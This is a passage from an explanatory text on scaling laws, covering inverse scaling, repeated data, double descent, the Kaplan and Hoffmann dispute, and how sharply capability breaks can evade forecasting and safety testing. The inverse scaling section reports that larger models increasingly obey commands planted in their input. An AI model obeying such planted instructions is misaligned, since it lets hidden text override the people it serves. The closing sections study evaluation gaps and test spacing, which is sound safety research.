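None of these theories explains why a larger model would do worse than a smaller one. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which this happens. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no first or second prizes. The models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and were trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers they sampled from each winning task, so wrong answer keys do not explain the results.

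McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by the likely cause.

| Likely cause | Tasks | Example of a larger model's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | 4 | It completes a famous quotation as usual when the prompt asks for a different ending |
| The model imitates human errors | 1 | It rejects a valid conclusion that people also tend to get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | It answers "dog" when asked what a beagle is not |
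| Solved examples in the prompt share a misleading pattern | 2 | It judges a bet by whether it paid off, not by the odds |

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then gave the 11 tasks to PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training the largest took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, around five times as much as any model in the contest. They classed six tasks as U-shaped, meaning that performance fell and then rose as the models got larger. Performance still got worse with size on four tasks and improved throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on some of the U-shaped tasks. The next table takes this into account.

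| PaLM's performance as size increases | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Falls, then recovers strongly | Rounding to significant figures; judging bets |
| Falls, then recovers only in part | Copying text that contains errors; changing the end of a quotation; answering negated questions; applying a rule of logic |
| Gets worse | Using redefined symbols; breaking a repeating pattern; choosing informative facts; ignoring instructions planted in the input |
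| Improves | Algebra with repetitive examples |

So only two of the 11 tasks show a fall followed by a strong recovery. GPT-4 did better on some of the others, with nearly perfect scores on the logic and algebra tasks and good results at choosing informative facts, but it scored below chance on quotations. On the betting task, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as its predecessors, since OpenAI may have changed more than the model's scale.

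Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shapes arise when a task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither and guess. Medium models do the distractor task and get the answer wrong, and large models do the real one. For negated questions with two options, let q be the chance that a model can answer the plain question, and r the chance that it then also takes account of the word "not". If it guesses whenever it cannot answer the plain question,

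accuracy = 0.5·(1 − q) + q·r

Suppose that q rises from 0.1 to 0.8 to 1 across three model sizes, while r rises from 0 to 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy goes from 45% to 18% to 90%, although both abilities improve at every step. Accuracy exceeds 50% only when r exceeds 0.5, however large q is. A forecaster could try to measure r separately by testing models on negated versions of questions they answer correctly in plain form. Wei and colleagues warn that this test would be imperfect, because the two abilities may affect each other. They call the explanation speculative and did not test it.

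Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. On the task with planted instructions, models had to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying any command in it. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to follow the pattern in the prompt, and then declined as they began to obey the planted commands. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have forecast steady improvement.

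How sharp these reversals look depends partly on the test. In the logic task, "Yes" is the right answer to every question, so a model that starts to prefer "No" falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. Reversals also depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a forecast for one prompt may fail for another. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the curves for the four tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse became flat or U-shaped. When the example also explained the reasoning, PaLM models of every size got almost every question in the logic task right.

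The phenomenon persists in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters from four families and found 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse. The share of such problems ranged from 3.9% to 11.3% depending on the benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. The gap is probably inflated, because the problems were chosen for showing it. Limiting the length of answers reversed the ranking, which again suggests that the larger models had the ability but used it badly. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea from model size to reasoning time, with tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer.

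### Which explanations can place a break in advance

The quantization model comes closest to predicting where a particular skill will appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. If a skill that helps with one token in 10,000 appears after a billion training tokens, a skill that helps with one in a million should appear after 100 billion. With α = 0.083, the rarer skill should also need a model about 70 times larger. The parity experiment, where a subtask 100 times rarer took about 42 times as many training steps rather than the predicted 100 times, gives an idea of the error. For language, the bigger difficulty is counting how often a skill such as planning or arithmetic is useful, and knowing which other skills it depends on.

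If d is known, the theory of Bahri and colleagues predicts the slopes on either side of a crossover. For deep networks, however, it gives the crossover's location only as somewhere between having too little data and having too small a model. A developer can find it by training a few small models on increasing amounts of data and seeing where each one levels off. This method does not help with a skill that none of the small models has.

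Work on induction heads and grokking gives conditions for an abrupt change, such as a second layer or a certain weight size, but no general rule for when it will happen in a new task. The distractor explanation mostly describes results after the fact. It allows for performance to recover at some scale but does not predict that scale, which could be beyond any model ever built. Two of the four tasks that McKenzie and colleagues put in this group were still getting worse at 540 billion parameters. Their most definite prediction is that larger models will remain vulnerable to planted instructions as long as training does not distinguish instructions from other text. They therefore think a change in training is more likely than added scale to reverse that curve.

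## Breaks that come from limited data, limited parameters or poor tuning

A developer's choices can also bend a scaling curve. The developer may enlarge the model without adding data, train on the same text many times, or use worse settings for some models than for others. A developer who identifies one of these causes can often remove the bend by training differently.

### Enlarging the model without adding data

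The joint law of Hoffmann and colleagues adds a parameter penalty A/N^α and a data penalty B/D^β to the floor E. The table applies their published constants to models of increasing size, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 2.39 |
| 10^10 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 2.19 |
| 10^11 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 2.11 |
| 10^12 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 2.07 |

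The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.19, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.04. No model trained on this much data, however large, can reach a loss below 2.03. Subtracting only E makes the log-log slope appear to weaken from −0.14 to −0.08 to −0.04. Subtracting 2.03 gives a constant slope of −0.34, so the curve has a floor but no break.

Unlike the entropy of text, this floor falls when the developer adds data. For the model with 10^12 parameters, ten times the data would cut the loss by 0.16, while ten times the parameters would cut it by only 0.02. So when outsiders hear that returns are slowing at an AI company, they need to know whether data kept pace with model size.

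Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they increased only model size or only the amount of data. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to keep a data shortage from hurting its performance.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI re-estimated the constants of the joint law, using the results of 240 training runs that they recovered from a published plot. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. Their estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

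With the unrounded estimates, the four losses in the table become 2.37, 2.17, 2.09 and 2.05. These are close to the original values, but the data penalty is 0.20 instead of 0.34. The curve therefore flattens in about the same place under both fits, though they give different estimates of how far additional data would lower the loss.

### Training on the same data many times

When fresh text runs out, a developer can make further passes over the same text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much these passes are worth. They kept the joint law but replaced the number of tokens D with an effective number:

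D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The next table follows from this formula.

| Passes over the data | Equivalent amount of fresh data, in multiples of U |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 44 | 15.1 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training on the same data four times is almost as good as training once on four times the data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. More passes helped noticeably, up to a total of about 16. On a plot of loss against compute, the curve would follow its usual trend for the first few passes and then flatten.

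Progress can continue long after that, but it takes far more compute. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by repeating the data and using larger models than would be efficient for a single pass. This took around 7,000 times the compute.

The formula cannot produce a rising loss, but the loss sometimes rose in the experiments. For example, some models trained for 44 passes got worse midway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that regularisation (settings that discourage a network from memorising its training data) could prevent this.

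Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, included the harm in the law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh and adds an overfitting penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The constant P sets the strength of the penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. In the most accurate version, each extra pass over the data adds a larger penalty than the last.

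They then used three different laws to choose models for the same 500 million unique tokens, and trained those models. The table gives each model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, so lower is better.

| What the law assumes about repeated data | Result with 10^19 FLOP | Result with 2 × 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| It is as good as fresh data | 18.95 (390 million parameters, 8 passes) | 20.44 (700 million, 10 passes) |
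| It gradually loses its value | 18.65 (550 million, 6 passes) | 19.34 (950 million, 7 passes) |
| It also causes overfitting | 18.48 (700 million, 5 passes) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3 passes) |

Doubling the compute made the model worse under the first two laws and better under the third. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that scaling had stopped working, even though splitting the same compute differently would have kept improving the model. The comparison covers small models and only two budgets, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

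The penalty also depends on weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced P by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens. Its loss was 3.88 with standard weight decay and a tuned number of passes, and 3.42 when weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes were tuned together.

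Xu and colleagues also found a fault in the form of the joint law. Because the law adds its two penalties, it implies that a shortage of data raises loss by the same amount in small and large models. In their experiments with repeated data, the increase was greater for larger models. The losses calculated above for 10^11 tokens therefore apply to a single pass. If a developer made many passes over the same tokens, the largest models would probably do worse than the joint law predicts.

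### Repeating a small part of the data

Developers often repeat some training text by accident because their methods for removing duplicates are imperfect, and they also repeat high-quality sources on purpose. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic studied this repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) by training models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times.

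The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, performing about as well as a model with 340 to 400 million parameters. Repeating a larger subset a few times or a tiny subset very many times did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range a model can memorise the subset, but only by using much of its capacity.

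Repeating training data bends the scaling curve. With 122 repeats, the loss followed a power law up to about 100 million parameters and then rose well above the trend. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters did better, performing like one 0.8 times its size. A forecaster who had only seen results for models of up to 100 million parameters trained with 122 repeats would have had almost no warning of the bend.

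The average loss also understated the harm to particular skills. With 3% repeated data, the worst-affected models did as well on general text as models at most 15% smaller. But some did only as well as models a third of their size when continuing a passage that had already appeared several times. The induction heads that support this kind of copying were also weaker.

Extrapolating from these results, Hernandez and colleagues predicted that even two repeats could noticeably harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues found four full passes nearly harmless, but under different conditions. They repeated the whole dataset, and their largest model had under 9 billion parameters. The prediction was also for training on only 100 billion tokens, and Hernandez and colleagues expected repetition to do less harm with longer training.

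### Double descent

In the experiments at Anthropic, the damage peaked at about the point where models could memorise the repeated text. This resembles double descent, in which test error falls as a network grows, rises near the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated it in modern deep networks in 2019. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes how the same pattern can appear as training gets longer. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back to three decades before it recently became well known and reproduces it in a linear model.

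Linear regression shows how the peak arises. Suppose that a model has 100 weights and that its inputs are independent and normally distributed. The training answers contain noise with a variance of 1, and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. If there are n training examples and n is above 101, the expected test error of the best-fitting weights, in excess of the noise, is

100/(n − 101)

If n is below 99, many sets of weights fit every example exactly. When training chooses the set with the smallest weights, the expected excess error is

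(1 − n/100) + n/(99 − n)

| Training examples | Expected excess error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 10.1 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 examples, essentially one set of weights fits them all, and these weights have to be large to reproduce the noise. Training can find a fit with small weights when there are far fewer examples, and the noise averages out when there are far more. Going from 50 to 110 examples makes the error about seven times larger. Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this effect. A developer who enlarges the model and keeps the data fixed crosses the same peak in error from the other side.

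The data and the training procedure affect how visible the peak is. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that wrong labels make the peak higher and shift it towards larger models, and that some networks show no peak. Stopping training early makes the peak less pronounced, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021).

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may also explain why double descent rarely appears in scaling studies of language models. Kaplan and colleagues looked for a comparable transition where model size matches dataset size and did not see one. A language model trained on a single pass through a huge body of text also stays far from fitting it perfectly.

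Double descent returns when training data is repeated. When Hernandez and colleagues took 90% of the training tokens from a repeated subset, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, the loss had a long plateau instead of a rise. Double descent therefore matters more to forecasters as developers make more passes over limited data.

### Longer pretraining that makes fine-tuning worse

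Developers now often train small models on far more text than would be efficient for a fixed training budget, a practice called overtraining. The usual rule of thumb, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately exceed it because a small model is cheap to run after training. Overtraining does not mean that the model overfits, and pretraining loss may keep improving throughout.

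Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

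Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They argue that parameters become more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues, so fine-tuning disrupts more of what the model has learned. They support this explanation with controlled experiments and a theoretical analysis.

A curve of pretraining loss does not show the reversal, so a forecaster who wants to predict the performance of a fine-tuned model would have to fine-tune several saved versions of the model and plot their scores. OLMo-1B is an extreme case, at around 3,000 tokens per parameter, and it is unclear where the reversal would begin in a much larger model. That point may also depend on the training settings, since *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links the effect to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step.

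### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best-known error in scaling research was about how to divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 5.4 times as large and uses about 1.9 times the data, while an even split increases both by a factor of about 3.2.

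The difference grows with scale. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's first method gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models close to both sizes, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. Extending Kaplan's rule in the same way to the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP used for Gopher gives roughly 480 billion parameters, about seven times the size of Chinchilla.

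Developers had followed the earlier advice and trained GPT-3 and Gopher on between one and two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. Human forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed in March 2022.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate. Developers normally lower it during training, and the model improves noticeably as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of data. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than that of a run planned to end at that point. Using these mid-run losses made training on less data look less effective than it is. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster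 than data.

They also pointed to the size of the models. Most of theirs had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Two studies from 2024 looked further into this, and *Small-Scale Experiments* summarises their findings. Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy to three choices:

- whether the parameter count includes the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers
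- how long the learning rate takes to rise at the start of training
- whether researchers tune the training settings separately for each scale

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), found that discrepancies between the major studies came from experiments at small scale.

Counting embeddings as parameters makes the most difference for small models. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. One of Kaplan's small models had two layers, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It had about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 6.8 million with them, 17 times as many. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, embeddings add only 5%. Including them therefore moves small models far to the right on the plot but barely moves large ones, so a power law in one count would be a bent curve in the other.

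*Small-Scale Experiments* found that the way parameters are counted matters less than one might expect, because all six methods it tried gave a reasonable scaling law. But a reasonable law for the loss can imply the wrong split of compute, so parameter counting could still be part of the explanation.

The later estimates mostly support an even split, though the third method used by Hoffmann and colleagues does not quite fit. Its constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts their other methods and the way they trained Chinchilla. They also reported an implausibly small uncertainty for that method's exponent, 0.46. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had fewer than 500. Besiroglu's corrected exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and is consistent with about 20 tokens per parameter.

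### The breakdown that Kaplan predicted

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their laws would fail. Under their rule, the amount of data D grows with compute C only as about C^0.26. If data is the limit, loss falls as D^(−0.095), or about C^(−0.025), but their compute law has loss falling faster, as C^(−0.050). The compute law's line must eventually cross below the data law's, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the amount of data allows.

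They placed the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), 10^12 parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because it is hard to locate the point where two lines with similar slopes cross. The paper gives two rounded versions of the rule for data, 2 × 10^10·C^0.27 and 4 × 10^10·C^0.26. The first puts the crossing near 10^4 petaflop/s-days and the second near 10^5.

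Kaplan and colleagues also made the bolder suggestion that the crossing might mark the point where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text and reached their best possible performance.

Gopher and Chinchilla each used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, close to this point. Chinchilla's better results show that Gopher had not reached the limit of what a model can learn from text. PaLM's largest model used about 29,000 petaflop/s-days and still beat chance on dozens of tasks that smaller models had failed. This is good evidence against a limit on performance at the central estimate, although PaLM's compute is within the estimate's tenfold margin of error.

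The contradiction almost disappears when data grows as C^0.5. By Kaplan's exponents, the lowest loss achievable with that data then falls as C^(−0.048), nearly parallel to the compute law, so the two lines would cross only at a far larger scale, if at all.

The joint law predicts a similar result for a developer who kept to Kaplan's rule. The parameter penalty would fall as C^(−0.25), but the data penalty only as C^(−0.076). The reducible loss falls quickly while the parameter penalty is larger. Once the data penalty dominates, the exponent approaches 0.076, half of the 0.15 that the best split achieves. This is a true break, and the developer could avoid it by dividing the same compute differently between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues were therefore right to expect problems with their recipe, but the recipe itself caused them, rather than a limit of transformers or text.

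The estimate of 1.7 nats is close to the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted two years later. This is probably a coincidence, because the two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently, and the corrected floor is 1.82.

### How poor tuning bends or hides a curve

The learning rate and weight decay are hyperparameters, settings that a developer chooses before training. Developers usually find good values by training the same model many times with different settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* tested how much of this searching a scaling law needs by fitting laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking the predictions on models of up to 268 million.

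| Settings tried at each model size | What the results showed |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too much noise to estimate a law |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolated poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need the most tuning. The share of randomly chosen settings that brought the loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best value found was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. If a researcher tries four random settings, the chance that none comes this close is about 72% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one. With 16 settings, the chances drop to 27% and 0.5%. A researcher who tries the same small number of settings at every size will usually get losses that are too high for the small models and nearly right for the large ones.

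Simple arithmetic shows how false bends can arise, though *Small-Scale Experiments* did not study them directly. Suppose that three well-tuned models, each ten times larger than the last, have reducible losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64. On log-log axes, these losses lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.097. The next table shows the effect of poor tuning that raises one of the losses by 5%.

| Poorly tuned model | Slope from small to medium | Slope from medium to large | What the curve seems to do |
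|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.097 | −0.097 | Stay straight |
| Small | −0.118 | −0.097 | Flatten |
| Medium | −0.076 | −0.118 | Steepen |
| Large | −0.097 | −0.076 | Flatten |

The same error can hide a real bend. If the true slope weakens from −0.118 to −0.076 and the medium model's loss is 5% too high, the three points form a straight line. Extending that line would make the forecast too optimistic. Training several seeds doesn't help, because every run uses the same poor settings, so the error does not average out.

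Other details of the method mattered less here. Even the roughest procedure gave a recognisable law if the researchers searched enough settings. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data then halved the squared prediction error, and lowering the learning rate during training cut it by 98%. This fits the history of the Kaplan and Hoffmann studies, where the learning rate also mattered a lot.

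These findings come from models far smaller than those that companies sell, so they can't show whether poor tuning explains any bend at the largest scales. They do suggest that tuning gets easier as models grow, because good settings become more common. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute rises with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million or 65,000 with 4 million. A researcher who finds a bend among small models can therefore search many more settings on both sides of it and see whether the bend remains.

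## How much warning a break gives

If a break lies above the largest model anyone has trained, researchers have measurements only from below it. How much they can learn about the break from those measurements depends mainly on how sharp it is.

### What shows below the break

Well below a break at scale d, a BNSL curve is lower than its first segment by a fraction of about

c1·f·(x/d)^(1/f)

Here c1 is the change in the exponent and f is the width of the break. The table extends the earlier worked example, where c1 = 0.4, to widths from smooth (f = 1) to sharp (f = 0.1). At a tenth of the scale where the sharp break occurs, a researcher whose runs vary by 1% would have to average about six billion billion runs to reduce the noise to the size of the drop.

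| Width f | Drop at a tenth of the break's scale | Drop at half the break's scale | Scale at which the drop reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 15% | d/39 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 4.4% | d/4.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.001% | 0.6% | d/1.8 |
| 0.1 | 4 parts in a trillion | 0.004% | d/1.1 |

These figures apply only if the forecaster knows the first segment exactly, so they make detection look easier than it is. In practice, the forecaster fits a line to the same points, and that line partly follows the bend. Suppose a smooth break lies at 10,000 and the forecaster has models at 10, 100 and 1,000. The last point is 3.7% below the first segment, but the best-fitting straight line comes within about 1% of all three points. Extending that line to 100,000 overestimates y by a factor of 2.4.

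Repeating the runs makes a smooth break easier to detect. With 1% noise and one run at each size, the bend in these three points is only slightly larger than its standard error. With ten runs at each size, the bend is about four times its standard error, which is good evidence that the curve has started to bend.

It is much harder to tell where the bend will end. When f = 1, the early drop is approximately c1·x/d, so early points determine little more than the ratio of c1 to d. Breaks with c1 = 0.4 at 10,000, c1 = 0.8 at 20,000 and c1 = 0.2 at 5,000 all share the same ratio, and their curves stay within 0.3% of each other up to x = 1,000. At x = 100,000, they are 62%, 76% and 46% below the extended first segment, respectively.

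### The four-digit addition experiment

Caballero and colleagues tried to forecast a sharp break under very favourable conditions. Their four-digit addition curve switches to a steeper power law at about 415 training examples. The network was a transformer with one block, two attention heads and a width of 128. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so they could run more than 1,000 seeds at each plotted training-set size.

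The formula extrapolated accurately only when the fitted points included training sets of at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the size at which the break occurred. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the accurate forecast extended to at most 1.4 times the largest size used in the fit.

The researchers then checked whether more seeds would have helped. They generated points exactly on the fitted curve, which imitates averaging over infinitely many seeds, and fitted the formula again. The fit now worked with points at 415 or above, but still not with points from below the break alone. In principle, the break slightly affects noiseless points on such a curve at every scale, so this limit probably comes from the finite precision of the computer and the fitting program, though both are far more precise than real measurements.

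Caballero and colleagues drew three conclusions:

1. If a break is sharp enough, perfect extrapolation requires data up to some minimum scale, however many seeds a researcher trains.
2. If another sharp break lies far enough above the largest fitted point, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.
3. If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitted point, the points below the break often do nothing to improve the forecast.

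When only one fitted point lies above a break, a forecaster still needs the points below it, because one point cannot determine a slope.

The experiment shows how little a forecaster gains from extra runs when a break is sharp, but it covers only one narrow task and a tiny network, so it doesn't show how common such breaks are. Forecasting is harder for large models because no developer can train a thousand copies of its largest model. Caballero and colleagues also generally found more variation between seeds when they increased the number of parameters than when they increased the amount of data.

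### How ordinary error grows with distance

Forecasts become less certain with distance even when the power law continues. An error in the fitted exponent tilts the line on a log-log plot, so, as Zhao and Ren explain, the uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data. If the floor is known and each of n runs has random error σ, the standard error of the forecast is

σ·√(1/n + (z − m)²/S)

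Here z is the logarithm of the scale in question, m is its average over the runs, and S is the sum of the runs' squared distances from m. For five runs evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from x = 10 to x = 1,000, each with 1% noise, the standard error is 0.4% in the middle of the data. It rises to 1.3% at ten times the largest run, 1.9% at a hundred times and 2.6% at a thousand times.

That growth is modest, but forecasters rarely know the floor. The next table compares two laws, y = 1.8 + 1.2·x^(−0.15) and y = 1.6 + 1.4·x^(−0.123). They differ by less than 0.3% between x = 1 and x = 100, so a researcher with data from that range could hardly tell them apart.

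| x | Loss with a floor of 1.8 | Loss with a floor of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 2.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 1.86 |

At a hundred times the largest measured scale, the laws' predictions differ by 0.05, which is as large as the difference in predicted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

*Small-Scale Experiments* reports the same problem with real models. It fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

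This affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they place the layers that keep a network's internal values in a stable range. The design that did worse at the tested sizes appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes when each had its own fitted floor, but it never caught up when both shared a floor. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the comparison at sizes close to those tested.

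A standard error covers noise and uncertainty in the exponent, but not a break. Suppose the five runs from x = 10 to x = 1,000 lie on the first segment of a curve with c0 = 0.1, followed by a sharp break at 10,000 with c1 = 0.4. The forecast for x = 100,000 is 0.316, with a 95% range of about 0.30 to 0.33, but the true value is 0.126. The range would have been right if the power law had continued, and the five runs contain no evidence that it would not.

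### The argument for unannounced abilities

These results support an argument that dangerous abilities could appear in a new model without warning:

1. Performance at some abilities breaks sharply as models grow.
2. A sharp break leaves no measurable trace at smaller scales.
3. The next model will be larger than any that researchers have tested.

The next model could therefore have a dangerous ability that earlier results gave no reason to expect. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) drew attention to the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

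Some abilities do break sharply, as four-digit addition does and as MMLU performance probably does at the threshold Du and colleagues found. But several of the jumps reported in 2022 disappeared when researchers scored the same answers differently, and some others may come from training only one model at each size. The argument also requires some dangerous abilities to break sharply. Unlike addition, planning a cyberattack takes many skills, which a model may acquire at different scales, so its overall performance could improve gradually. But if an attack fails whenever one step fails, the success rate could stay near zero until the model masters the last missing skill.

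A sharp break gives no warning in the headline score, as the early-warning calculation shows, but other measurements may still show progress. On the earlier ten-token task, raising a model's accuracy per token from 50% to 60% raises its pass rate only from 0.1% to 0.6%. On a test of 200 questions, that is about one more correct answer, which could easily be luck. But the same test contains 2,000 answer tokens, and if errors are independent, the ten-point rise in accuracy per token is more than six times its standard error. Testers may also get earlier signals by giving models hints or fine-tuning them on the task.

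This is the best objection to the argument, but it has limits. On MMLU, the probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold at which their scores began to rise. Testers also have to know which precursor to measure, which is difficult for an ability that nobody has thought of. And they have to judge how far the precursor can rise before the ability becomes dangerous.

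Whether the next model lies beyond tested scales depends on the developer, who can increase scale in smaller steps or test saved versions of the model during training. The developer can also test the finished model before release. Even if nobody forecast an ability, the developer can therefore still find it before the public has access to it.

That safeguard works only if the tests bring out what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its published history of its safety policy that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. In February 2026, it said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than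 it would like. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during training or internal use.

The argument justifies testing every substantially larger model, regardless of the forecast. It does not show that a sudden dangerous jump is likely in any particular model, because nobody knows what share of dangerous abilities breaks sharply.

### How far apart safety tests can be

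If forecasters cannot rule out a sharp break, the spacing of tests limits how far past one a model can get before anyone checks. If a developer tests each time scale grows by a factor of k, a break could fall just after one test, and by the next the model could be at almost k times the scale at which the break occurred. The table shows how far the error rate, minus its floor, would have fallen below the old trend by then, for a sharp break with f = 0.1.

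| Growth in scale between tests | Fall with c1 = 0.4 | Fall with c1 = 2 | Tests needed per hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24% | 75% | 7 |
| 4 times | 43% | 94% | 4 |
| 10 times | 60% | 99% | 2 |

If the exponent changes by a large amount, most of the improvement can happen between two tests, even when the developer tests each time the model doubles in size. Closer spacing is still useful because it limits how much larger the model can become before the developer responds.

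Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, so tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency is a ninefold increase. If a break came just after one test, a model could therefore reach up to four times the effective compute at the break before the next scheduled test.

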